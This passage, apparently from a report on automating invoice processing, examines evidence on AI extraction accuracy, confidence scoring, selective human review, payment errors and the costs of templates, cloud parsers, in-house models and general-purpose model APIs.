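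### Back-office savings, and buying against building

The report's findings on paperwork are more encouraging than its headline. Challapally and colleagues list document automation for contracts and forms among the successful uses. Some companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing. The report doesn't separate the savings from these two activities, or give the number of companies or the volume of documents.

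These savings may explain why some useful projects look like disappointments. One manufacturing executive said, "We're processing some contracts faster, but that's all that has changed." This is a poor result to a researcher looking for changes across an industry, but it may be all that a company wanted from contract-processing software.

The researchers report that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools built internally. These rates conflict with the earlier figures, in which only 25% of task-specific pilots succeeded, because any mix of the two groups would average at least 33%. The samples or the definitions must differ.

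A table in the same report gives almost identical numbers, 66% and 33%, as shares of all deployments rather than as success rates. The researchers say that companies attempted far more internal projects than purchases. If bought tools still made up two-thirds of deployments, their success rate must have been more than twice that of internal projects.

Challapally and colleagues caution that companies that buy AI systems may differ from those that build them in technical skill and willingness to take risks. The result is also little help in choosing between general-purpose and purpose-built models. Uber built its own system around GPT-4, while a company that buys Ramp's software gets general-purpose models from a vendor. A company can also buy a purpose-built invoice parser or train one itself.

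### What accounts-payable surveys measure

Surveys of accounts departments are closer to the subject. *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026), from the research firm Ardent Partners, reports that in 2025 an invoice cost an average of $9.84 and took an average of 8.2 days to process, and that an average of 18.4% of invoices were exceptions. The underlying study, Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables 2025* (2025), surveyed 204 accounts-payable professionals.

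An exception is an invoice that someone has to investigate. Thomson Reuters' *3 AP metrics that matter* mentions errors, missing information and approval problems as causes. An exception rate of 18.4% therefore doesn't mean that software misread 18.4% of invoices. Some exceptions come from misread values, but many would occur even if software read every value correctly. The rate also leaves out invoices with misread values that nobody notices.

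Far more invoices need human work than become exceptions. Quadient's *Which accounts payable automation trends will matter most in 2026?* reports that companies process 32.6% of invoices without human intervention. Quadient sells invoice software and doesn't explain how it got the figure. But The Hackett Group, a consulting firm, singled out companies with a rate of 30% or more in a 2025 study of invoice software, which suggests such rates were still notable. If Quadient's and Ardent's averages applied to the same companies, people would handle about 67% of invoices, and about 49% of all invoices would need routine human work without being exceptions.

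Ardent also reports that its "best-in-class" companies have 47% fewer exceptions than the rest and process more than 1.8 times as many invoices straight through. Given the average exception rate of 18.4%, this implies rates of about 11% for the best and 20% for the others. Thomson Reuters quotes a wider gap from Ardent's research, 9% against 22%.

These differences don't show what AI contributes. Ardent defines the best-in-class as the fifth of companies with the lowest costs and shortest processing times, so their lower costs and faster processing follow from the definition. They also have 1.4 times as many suppliers who can send invoices electronically. If those invoices arrive as structured data, the software doesn't have to extract the data from a page, so a company could raise its straight-through rate by receiving more of them, without changing its extraction model.

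Ardent Partners' *The State of AP 2026 Pt. 1* (2026) describes AI as beginning to reshape invoice processing and exception handling. The invoice-software vendor xSuite reports that 58% of organisations are using or piloting AI in accounts payable, a figure that combines daily users with companies only trying it out. xSuite blames slow progress on data quality, skills and integration, "not the technology itself", but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the technology.

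### Later surveys of AI errors

In two surveys from 2026, finance staff were asked whether AI errors had got past their checks. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. In *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026), more than six in ten financial professionals believed that flawed AI content had reached clients.

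These survey figures count companies or people who know or suspect that an AI error has got past review at least once, so they can be high even when errors are rare. If a firm sends out 1,000 documents and each has an independent 0.1% chance of containing an AI error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The surveys show that review misses some errors, but they cover AI-generated content of all kinds, so they can't give an error rate for invoice fields.

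### Which results reach the public

Vendors choose which customers to write about. Suppose 20 companies install the same software. Five cut their handling time by 60%, ten cut it by 20%, and five give up without saving anything. The average saving is 25%, but a reader who sees only the five best cases will expect 60%. Custom Goods Logistics may be a typical Vroozi customer or an unusually successful one, and one published case isn't enough to tell which.

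Surveys of failed projects also have selection effects. Challapally and colleagues note that companies willing to discuss their difficulties may be unusually experimental or unusually cautious. Reporters then choose which surveys to cover, and they favor a figure of 95% over one of 75% because it makes a better headline.

The choice of baseline also favours new systems. Uber Freight, Custom Goods Logistics and UPS all replaced manual work, as did the companies in the MIT report that ended outsourcing contracts. If an invoice takes 17 minutes by hand, ten with a good purpose-built parser and nine with a general-purpose model, a company that moves straight from manual work to the general-purpose model can report saving eight minutes per invoice, or 47%, even though the parser would have saved seven of those minutes. None of these deployment reports compares a general-purpose model with a purpose-built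 system, so they are much better evidence for automation than for a particular kind of model.

A total saving is just as hard to interpret without the number of documents processed. In PYMNTS's *Expeditors’ AI Agents Save 128,000 Hours a Year* (2026), a logistics company credits its top 150 AI agents with that saving, which equals the work of 64 full-time employees at 2,000 hours a year each. The saving would be an excellent 15 minutes or so per document if the agents processed 500,000 documents a year, but only about nine seconds if they processed 50 million. The total also leaves out any agents outside the top 150 that saved little or took up more staff time than they saved.

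## Calculating how many errors get through and how much must be reviewed

Before a company lets software write to its accounts, it needs to estimate how many wrong records will get through and how many invoices its clerks will still have to check. Deployment reports seldom give either number, but the company can calculate both from a test on its own documents.

### From field accuracy to whole invoices

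Suppose a system reads each field correctly with probability *p*, and an error in one field doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance that all *n* fields on a document are right is then *p*ⁿ. With 20 fields, as on the McWilliam Piping invoice, small differences in field accuracy matter a lot:

| Field accuracy | Invoices fully right | Faulty invoices per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 33,200 |
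| 99% | 82% | 18,200 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 9,500 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2,000 |

To get 95% of such invoices fully right, a company would need a field accuracy of 99.74%.

In practice errors often cluster, because a bad scan can spoil ten values at once while a clean PDF has no errors. At 98% field accuracy, an invoice with 20 values has 0.4 wrong on average. If no invoice had more than one wrong value, 40% of invoices would be faulty. If every faulty invoice had all 20 values wrong, only 2% would be. If errors were independent, 33% would be faulty, which is near the top of that range.

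Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, give both field and document accuracy for the same outputs, so their results provide a test of the formula. These are GPT-5's scores on their four tasks:

| Task | Fields | Field accuracy | Predicted by *p*ⁿ | Documents fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
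| Personal information | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 73% | 76% |

The formula works well for the two tasks with seven fields. With 56 fields, far more documents were fully right than the formula predicts, because errors clustered in the same documents. The insurance result is lower than predicted, perhaps because some fields were much harder than others. For example, if two fields have accuracies of 100% and 50%, the average is 75% and the formula predicts that 56% of documents will have both right, but only 50% will. The scores also suggest that there were only about 30 claims, so chance could explain the gap. A company that has test documents should count how many are fully right instead of using the formula.

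### Blank fields and plausible wrong values

Two systems with the same field accuracy can let different numbers of errors through. If a supplier moves the total on its invoice, a template system may find nothing in the old place and leave the field blank, which a clerk will notice. A general-purpose model is supposedly more likely to return a wrong value that looks right.

Tests of page reading partly support this. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on pages of web text and had 15 systems transcribe them, to see whether a system shown "prbolem" would write "problem". Traditional OCR programs never restored the original word when it had been scrambled. Such restorations made up 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors on scrambled English words, and 59% of the errors of olmOCR-2, a vision model specialised for reading documents. But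 Gemini 3 Flash made no such restorations, so the fault isn't common to all general-purpose models.

Rewriting is probably a greater risk for names than for amounts, because an amount has no usual spelling for a model to change it to. For example, a model might change "McWilliam Piping" to the more common-looking "McWilliams Piping".

General-purpose models can also make errors that a clerk would spot at once. In *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026), vision models reading printed Greek and Arabic editions sometimes got stuck repeating text or switched to the wrong script. But when characters were deliberately altered, all five models strayed further from the printed text than the traditional programs did.

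Older systems make silent errors too. The misread $688.40 on the piping invoice came from OCR, and the LayoutLM model that Mehra and colleagues trained returned a net amount as the gross. A template that reads a fixed position will return whatever number has moved there. Older systems and general-purpose models therefore differ more on missing values, which a general-purpose model may invent, than on misread ones. Neither transcription study tested a template-based invoice reader, so they don't show how often one fails silently.

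### Choosing which invoices a person checks

Selective review means sending only the doubtful documents to a person. The software gives each invoice a confidence score, such as the score of its least certain field, and accepts the invoice if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among accepted invoices but leaves clerks more invoices to check.

A hypothetical company processes 100,000 invoices a year, each with 20 fields, at 99% field accuracy. If errors are independent, about 82,000 invoices are correct and 18,000 are faulty. This example assumes that a loose threshold accepts 90% of the correct invoices and 30% of the faulty ones, a medium threshold accepts 75% and 10%, and a strict threshold accepts 60% and 3%. It also assumes that clerks catch 90% of the faulty invoices they check.

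| Policy | Accepted automatically | Faulty among accepted | Checked by clerks | Faulty but missed by clerks | Total faulty in accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100,000 | 18,000 (18.0%) | 0 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Loose threshold | 79,200 | 5,400 (6.8%) | 20,800 | 1,260 | 6,660 |
| Medium threshold | 63,300 | 1,800 (2.8%) | 36,700 | 1,620 | 3,420 |
| Strict threshold | 49,740 | 540 (1.1%) | 50,260 | 1,746 | 2,286 |
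| Check everything | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The first checks are the most useful. Moving from no review to the loose threshold takes about two invoice checks for each faulty record prevented. Moving from loose to medium takes about five, from medium to strict about 12, and from strict to checking everything about 100. Whether that last step is worthwhile depends on the cost of a check and of an error.

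Under the strict threshold, clerks let through more than three times as many faulty invoices as the software accepts, so the company would gain more from improving the clerks' checks than from raising the threshold further.

### Which confidence scores predict errors

The example assumes a good confidence score. Researchers usually measure how good a score is by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

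Four studies from 2026 compare ways of producing the score:

- Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested GPT-4o on invoice fields. This is Nitesh Kumar of the software company Perfios, not the Kumar who built Mercoa's invoice reader.
- Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested a Qwen model and a Gemini model on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising forms. The team works at OCBC, a bank in Singapore.
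- Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, used Claude Sonnet 5's output for 800 receipts.
- Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, tested a small Qwen model that they had trained on about 130,000 pages.

| Study | Token probabilities | Model's own statement | Agreement over five runs | Combined signals |
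|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Jin and colleagues | – | 0.550–0.736 | 0.544–0.728 | 0.908–0.996 |
| Gurram | – | 0.845 | – | 0.925 |
| Munim and colleagues | 0.919–0.969 | – | – | – |

A model's stated confidence is usually a weak guide to whether its answer is correct, though its reliability varies between models. The 0.845 is for Claude Sonnet 5, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.610 on the same kind of receipts. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026), which covers more than 70,000 extracted values, found models ranging from almost perfectly calibrated to severely overconfident. In one of the bank's examples, Gemini returned the time of printing as the invoice date, with a stated confidence of 94%.

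Repeated runs do little better, even at five times the cost, because models often make the same mistake again, as in the consistency tests described earlier.

Token probabilities worked much better for the land records, partly because of how the researchers combined them. Suppose a model writes 688.40 for 638.40 one digit at a time. It may give the first 6 a probability of 99% and the 8 after it only 55%. The first digit's probability doesn't reveal the error, and averaging over all the digits makes it harder to detect. Munim and colleagues therefore used the lowest probability in each value. On the index pages, which list record and plot numbers, the first token's probability had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.64. But *Can You Trust the Confidence?* found that the first token's probability worked better than the average, so the best method probably depends on the type of field.

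Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Goh and Mueller could not get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro and note that Anthropic's models don't expose them. Access to them is an advantage of running an open model, whether or not a company fine-tunes it.

### What combined signals add, and where they stop working

The most reliable scores use evidence from outside the model. Jin and colleagues check whether the value is legible and matches the OCR text, whether it is where similar documents have that field, whether it passes arithmetic and format rules, and whether a second model returns the same value. Kumar sends the same model two prompts, one asking for each field and the other asking what the document contains. Disagreement between the answers suggests that the value may be wrong.

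With a target of at most 10% errors, the bank's team could accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields based on the models' own statements. Using the combined score, which included the second model, raised this to between 49% and 72%. But a 10% error rate is far too high for most accounts departments. At a 5% target, the team could accept only 28% of fields on the real invoices. Even then, an invoice with 20 accepted values, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, would be entirely correct only 36% of the time.

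The extraction was also poor, as both models got only about half the fields on the real invoices right. A company with more accurate extraction could accept many more fields.

Kumar's headline result of 99.1% accuracy when the software accepts 80% of fields can't be right as stated, because 26.6% of all the fields were wrong. Even if all 20 fields sent to review out of every 100 were wrong, 6.6 of the 80 accepted fields would be too, so accuracy could be at most about 92%. The abstract gives the same 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which may be a smaller group.

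Goh and Mueller, who work at Cleanlab and were testing its scoring method, are similarly optimistic when they describe teams that review only 1–5% of cases. On their own four tasks, between 24% and 70% of GPT-5's outputs contained an error, so a company with similar results would have to review far more.

Correct values are harder to tell from incorrect ones on new types of document. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer on internal signals from a small vision model that locates each value on the page. The scorer's AUROC for predicting whether a value was right was 0.914 on familiar document types, but 0.622 and 0.793 on two new ones. Labelling about 120 fields from a new type greatly improved a related score that predicts whether the marked location is right.

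The bank's score also relies on similar past layouts, and the team expects unfamiliar ones to go to a person for review. A clerk may therefore still have to check a new supplier's first invoice, even if a general-purpose model reads it correctly.

Purpose-built models can also support selective review. Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026) fine-tuned transformers on receipts and had the software return a set of possible answers instead of a score. With the allowed error rate set to 2%, the set contained the right answer 98.3% of the time, and in 70% of cases it held only one answer. The other 30% would need a person or another check.

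### Thresholds that miss their target

A company sets its threshold on one group of documents and applies it to another, so the error rate can exceed the target. Gurram tested this by repeatedly dividing the receipts into two halves. With a 10% target, a common method gave an average error rate of 10.5% on an earlier, smaller set and exceeded the target in half of the trials. When a more flexible scorer was trained on the same fields used to set the threshold, the average rose to 12.7%, and the error rate exceeded the target in 95% of trials.

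Using separate documents for the two steps brought the average on the full set down to 9.6%, with 32% of fields accepted. Nearly half the trials still exceeded 10%, because a method that meets a target on average will often miss it in individual trials. A stricter method missed the target in only 3% of trials but accepted 17% of fields.

These rates probably overstate the real errors. Three people checked 149 accepted fields and found two wrong, or 1.3%. The automatic scoring had often marked correct values as wrong, which made the thresholds stricter than necessary.

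The land-record system's score worked well on a narrow task. With a threshold of 0.99, the system sent 53% of index pages to a quick check, and 99.3% of those pages were fully right. When Munim and colleagues instead chose the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on one group of villages, accuracy on the test villages was 98.7%. The score was less useful for long text. On full land records, owners' names and addresses reached the 0.99 threshold on only 0.6% of pages. An invoice reader could have the same problem with item descriptions, in which case the company might use amounts, dates and identifiers to decide how to check each invoice.

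### How large a test must be

If a test finds no errors in *n* independent documents, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. When the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the upper bound.

A test that finds no faulty invoices among 100 therefore supports only the claim that fewer than 3% are faulty. Supporting a rate below 0.5% takes about 600 invoices with no faults, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the test finds one faulty invoice, supporting the 0.5% claim takes about 950 invoices in total, and if it finds two, about 1,260.

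The 600 must be invoices that the software would accept. If half of all invoices pass the threshold, the company needs about 1,200 invoices with correct reference records. It should set the threshold before the test, because one chosen afterward to exclude every error would make the result look better than it is.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends separate limits for critical fields such as amounts and identifiers, so that good results on addresses can't hide bad ones on totals. It also warns that invoices from one supplier may not be independent. Six hundred error-free invoices from McWilliam Piping would be weak evidence of accuracy on other suppliers' invoices.

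Fields on the same document aren't independent. Gurram estimated that this clustering roughly halved the information in the receipt data. By that estimate, 600 error-free fields from 30 invoices provide about as much information as 300 independent ones, so the upper bound on the error rate is 1% instead of 0.5%.

### Comparing models with lawyers

Software can make mistakes and still be more accurate than people. The best-known direct comparison, *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), reports that the best models made the right decision on 92% of legal invoices, compared with 72% for experienced lawyers. All the researchers work at Onit, which sells software for managing legal bills and holds the paper's copyright.

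The task was to judge whether law firms' bills followed a client's billing rules, such as those on expense limits and clerical work. The test used 50 invoices with 492 line items, some from real clients and some synthetic. Nine experienced reviewers set the reference answers by consensus. Other lawyers and billing staff then each judged some of the invoices, and six general-purpose models judged them too.

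GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest accuracy on whole invoices. On line items, Gemini had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.43 for the experienced lawyers. GPT-4o took about four seconds per invoice, while the experienced lawyers took more than three minutes.

The gap is large, but the conditions probably favoured the models. The researchers refined the prompts repeatedly to improve accuracy, and they don't mention using separate invoices to do so. The human reviewers had one attempt and none of the background they would normally have about the case or the client. They matched the reference answers 72% of the time on average under the strict rules, and 78% when asked what they would do in practice.

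The reference answers are also partly a matter of opinion. The nine experts agreed well on which items to dispute but only weakly on why, with a kappa of 0.331, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each lawyer was in effect measured against the combined judgement of nine others. With only 50 invoices, the true rate behind the 92% could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 98%.

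The study is reasonable evidence that models can apply written billing rules more consistently than individual reviewers. It didn't measure how accurately models or reviewers copy values from a page, and it didn't include a purpose-built system.

### How well people check pre-filled records

Clerks who check a completed record may trust it too much. Munim and colleagues tested this with four operators, who typed some pages by hand and corrected the model's drafts of others. The reference transcriptions had been made manually earlier, so they may contain mistakes too.

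| Task | Fully right when typed | Fully right when checked | Speed-up from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index pages | 56 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 3.0 times |
| Full records | 14 of 60 | 37 of 60 | 2.9 times |

Pre-filled drafts didn't make the results worse. If the 60 index-page drafts were as accurate as those in the main test, about eight contained an error before checking, and one still did afterwards. That suggests a catch rate close to the 90% assumed in the example of 100,000 invoices, but eight drafts are too few for a reliable estimate. Of the 60 full records, 23 still differed from the reference after checking, mostly because a one-character difference in a long name or address was enough to fail the page.

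The operators also had good reason to pay attention. They were in a timed study, and if the drafts were as accurate as in the main test, about one in eight index pages and more than two-thirds of full records contained an error. A clerk who finds only one mistake in 200 invoices may start approving them without checking. Ramp found that some of its users approved expenses this way.

Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers correct an error, accept one, change a value that was right, or pass an unclear case to someone else. Ordinary review records don't show which errors reviewers accepted. A company can estimate how many there are by having a second person check a sample, or by adding invoices with known errors to the queue and removing those invoices before payment.

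### Payment errors that better reading won't prevent

Companies already make payment errors, and only some of them come from misread invoices. The payment-security company Trustmi analysed $240 billion in payments over a year and says it stopped errors affecting $1 in every $48, according to *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026). Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half the affected value, data-entry mistakes 20% and currency mismatches another 20%.

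By these figures, data-entry mistakes affected about $1 billion, or 0.4% of the total. Reading every document perfectly might have prevented many of these mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a company from paying the same invoice twice. Trustmi sells software to catch such errors. Its figures measure amounts of money, so they don't show what share of invoices had a problem.

Trustmi also examined a year of records from one large company and found 59 invoices that the company had probably paid twice. It had not confirmed them as losses. In 61% of these cases, the two invoice numbers differed slightly, for instance by an added letter. Software that misreads one character of an invoice number can create the same kind of difference, and a check for identical numbers alone won't find the duplicate.

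## Calculating what each approach costs

A company can compare the approaches by estimating what each would cost in a year:

C = F + N(k + r·h + e·L)

- *F* is the fixed cost of building and maintaining the system.
- *N* is the number of documents.
- *k* is the cost of processing one document, such as the model or parser fee.
- *r* is the share of documents that a person reviews, and *h* is the cost of one review.
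- *e* is the share that reach the accounts with an undetected error, and *L* is the average loss from such a document.

A build cost has to be spread over the years of use. A system that costs $90,000 to build, lasts three years and takes $10,000 a year to maintain has an *F* of $40,000.

The company can estimate *r* and *e* from a test on its own invoices. The cost of a review, *h*, is also easy to estimate. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and needs two minutes, *h* is $1. The loss from an error, *L*, is much harder to estimate because most errors are harmless and a few are expensive. If one faulty record in 100 leads to a lost payment the size of the McWilliam Piping invoice, $1,533.14, and every faulty record takes a clerk ten minutes to correct, *L* is about $15 + $5 = $20.

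### Where the money goes

With templates, *F* grows with the number of layouts, and *k* is little more than the price of OCR. A model trained in-house needs labelled documents for training and engineers for maintenance. With a cloud parser, the customer pays for integration and then pays a fee per page.

A company that uses a general-purpose model through an API (a connection to the provider's servers) first pays to prepare the schema, prompts, checks and test documents, then pays for the tokens it uses. If it runs an open model itself, it pays for graphics processors and engineers instead of tokens. Fine-tuning adds the cost of collecting examples and retraining.

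Graphics processors are cheap per invoice only when they are busy. Suppose one rents for $3 an hour and reads two pages a second. It could read 100,000 one-page invoices in 14 hours for $42. If the company keeps it running all year so that invoices never wait, it costs $26,280, or 26 cents per invoice. At 10 million invoices a year, the same processor costs about a quarter of a cent per invoice.

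### Prices in late 2026

The number of tokens in a page depends on the provider. A letter-size page scanned at 200 dots per inch measures 1,700 by 2,200 pixels. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI divides the image into 32-pixel squares and bills each as 1.2 tokens. This page has 54 × 69 = 3,726 squares, so it counts as 4,472 tokens at full size. A setting that shrinks large images limits the count to 3,000 tokens.

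Newer Claude models use at most 4,784 tokens per image, according to Anthropic's *Vision*. Anthropic charges for each PDF page as both an image and text, and the text typically adds 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, according to its *PDF support*. Gemini uses 560 tokens per PDF page by default, and Google's *Media resolution* says higher settings rarely improve the reading of standard documents.

Actual token use can differ from the documented figures. In *Gemini API*, a post on Google's developer forum, Fredrik1 describes about 1,400 PDF pages that exceeded a limit of 1,048,576 tokens. That is at least 749 tokens a page, whereas the documentation for that older model gave 258. A company should therefore measure token use on its own invoices.

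The table below assumes that a one-page invoice takes 5,000 input tokens, including the prompt and schema, and 500 output tokens. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, except the standard rate for GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI lists separately. All three providers charge half price for work that can wait, as most invoices can.

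| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per 1,000 invoices | At half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until December 31, 2026 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $5.63 | $2.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 1, 2027 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $11.25 | $5.63 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $15.00 | $7.50 |
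| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $30.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $60.00 | $30.00 |

Gemini would probably cost less than the table shows because it uses fewer tokens per page. At the default setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash would currently cost about $3 per 1,000 invoices.

Cloud providers charge for parsing by the page or document. AWS's *Amazon Textract pricing* lists $10 per 1,000 invoice pages, or $8 after the first million pages in a month. Microsoft also charges about $10 per 1,000 pages, according to ERP Research, a software comparison site. Google Cloud's *Document AI pricing* lists $0.10 per invoice of up to ten pages. A ten-page invoice therefore costs the same at Google as at AWS's standard rate, but 1,000 one-page invoices cost $100 at Google, compared with $10 at AWS.

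Google's custom extractor costs $30 per 1,000 pages whether the customer runs it on a generative model or a custom-trained one, so the choice between the approaches doesn't affect *k* in that product.

The cheapest general-purpose models now cost less per page than plain OCR, for which AWS and Google both charge $1.50 per 1,000 pages. Older advice treated OCR as the cheaper option. For example, *OCR vs LLM for invoice processing*, published by RaftLabs, a firm that builds such systems, estimates that language models cost 10 to 50 cents per document and OCR costs 1 to 5 cents. Its figures are based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that are now well out of date.

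### The bill for 100,000 and for 10 million invoices

No study has measured review rates for all the approaches on the same invoices. This example therefore assumes that, for every system, 30% of invoices are reviewed at $1 each and 1% contain an undetected error that costs $20. Review then costs an average of 30 cents per invoice, and errors cost 20 cents.

The fixed costs are also assumptions. The template figure is $30,000 a year plus $60 for each layout, with 400 layouts at the lower volume and 5,000 at the higher one. The self-hosted model's $150,000 includes two graphics processors running all year.

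| Approach | Fixed cost | Processing per invoice | Total, 100,000 invoices | Total, 10 million invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with OCR | $54,000 or $330,000 | 0.15¢ | $104,150 | $5,345,000 |
| Model trained and run in-house | $120,000 | 0.2¢ | $170,200 | $5,140,000 |
| Cloud parser at AWS's price | $30,000 | 1¢ | $81,000 | $5,130,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol by API | $40,000 | 1.5¢ | $91,500 | $5,190,000 |
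| GPT-6 Luna by API | $40,000 | 0.075¢ | $90,075 | $5,047,500 |
| Fine-tuned general model, self-hosted | $150,000 | in fixed cost | $200,000 | $5,150,000 |

At 100,000 invoices, the fixed cost determines the ranking. Choosing between Sol and Luna changes the bill by only $1,425 a year, less than the cost of a few days of an engineer's time. The parser is cheapest because the example assumes it takes slightly less work to set up, which won't be true for every company.

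At 10 million invoices, review and errors cost $5 million, and the approaches differ by at most about $300,000. If each review costs $1, a change of three percentage points in the review rate would cancel that difference. Each percentage point costs one cent per invoice, the same as AWS's fee for reading the page.

These are the effects of changing one assumption at a time for GPT-6.2 Sol:

| Change | Effect at 100,000 invoices | Effect at 10 million invoices |
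|---|---|---|
| Review rate falls from 30% to 20% | −$10,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| A review takes one minute instead of two | −$15,000 | −$1,500,000 |
| Undetected errors fall from 1% to 0.5% | −$10,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Average loss per error is $100 instead of $20 | +$80,000 | +$8,000,000 |
| Token prices double | +$1,500 | +$150,000 |
| Fixed cost halves | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |

The loss per error has the largest effect on total cost, and companies are least likely to know it. A company that pays large invoices and rarely recovers a wrong payment should choose the system with the fewest undetected errors, almost regardless of its price. For other companies, the review rate usually matters most at high volume.

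A more expensive model can therefore cost less overall. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 4.5 cents more per invoice than Sol, so it saves money if it lowers the review rate by more than 4.5 percentage points. Luna is cheaper than Sol per invoice, but it costs more overall if it raises the review rate by more than 1.4 points.

RaftLabs reports that in its own projects, OCR with templates got every field right on 91% of invoices in familiar formats, while a language model did so on 95%. On new formats, the figures were 68% and 93%. If every faulty invoice costs $1 to review, the language model saves an average of 4 cents in review costs per invoice on familiar formats and 25 cents on new ones. As language model prices fall, the model becomes the cheaper option once its extra processing cost per invoice is below these savings.

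In RaftLabs' example, GPT-4o cost 16.5 cents more per document than OCR, so it saved money only on new formats. GPT-6.2 Sol now costs about the same as that OCR service, which would make the language model cheaper on both new and familiar formats. RaftLabs doesn't say how many invoices it tested, and a real system can't send exactly the faulty invoices to review.

RaftLabs recommends a hybrid, with templates for the 60–70% of invoices in known formats and a language model for the rest. At Sol's price, avoiding 65% of model calls on 100,000 invoices would save about $975 a year, before OCR costs. That would hardly cover the cost of maintaining a second system.

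### When a purpose-built model repays its build cost

A purpose-built model that costs more to build but less per document breaks even at this yearly volume:

N = difference in fixed cost / difference in cost per document

With equal review and error rates, only *k* differs. The model trained in-house in the example has a fixed cost of $120,000 and costs 0.2 cents per invoice. It breaks even with the alternatives at these volumes:

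| Alternative | Difference in fixed cost | Saving per invoice | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's invoice parser, 10¢ | $90,000 | 9.8¢ | 920,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 6¢ | $80,000 | 5.8¢ | 1.4 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.5¢ | $80,000 | 1.3¢ | 6.2 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol at half price, 0.75¢ | $80,000 | 0.55¢ | 14.5 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, 0.075¢ | $80,000 | none | never |

Small differences in accuracy change the break-even volumes a lot. If training on the company's own invoices lowers the review rate by three percentage points, the saving over Sol rises to 4.3 cents and the break-even volume falls to 1.9 million. If the trained model needs three points more review because new suppliers keep appearing, it never breaks even.

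The main reasons for a company to build its own model are therefore that it expects fewer errors or has to keep documents on its own machines. Lower processing costs alone justified building one more easily in 2024, when Ramp fine-tuned its receipt models. They can still justify it for a company that would otherwise have to process tens of millions of documents with an expensive model.

### Reasoning and agents

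A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per invoice, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and providers charge for these as output. Adding 4,000 reasoning tokens to the 500-token answer raises the cost per invoice from 1.5 to 5.5 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, and from 6 to 22 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Customers can limit the cost of reasoning but can't always avoid it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max", with no option to turn reasoning off. According to *OpenAI*, a listing by the reseller OpenRouter, a typical request in the model's "pro" mode costs several times more than the same request without it.

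Agents cost more because every step sends another request. Suppose an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 enters an invoice into the ERP system by operating its screens in ten steps. According to Anthropic, the tools for controlling a computer add about 4,500 tokens to each request. Each request also includes 5,000 tokens for the invoice and prompt, so the ten requests use 95,000 input tokens, which cost 38 cents. If the agent writes 300 tokens at each step, the output costs another 6 cents. The total is 44 cents before adding screenshots, almost 15 times the price of a single call.

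Caching the repeated input would reduce the total to about 12 cents. If the company uses the agent only for the 30% of invoices that would otherwise go to a clerk, the average cost across all invoices is about 4 cents each. The agent would save 15 cents of review if it correctly resolved half of those cases, but nothing if it only repeated what a single call had already done.

### How prices moved in 2025 and 2026

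The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen quickly. Tunguz, an investor, estimated in December 2025 that the same capability cost 98% less than in March 2023. The estimate divides token prices by an average score on 20 general benchmarks, so it is only a rough guide to the price of reading an invoice.

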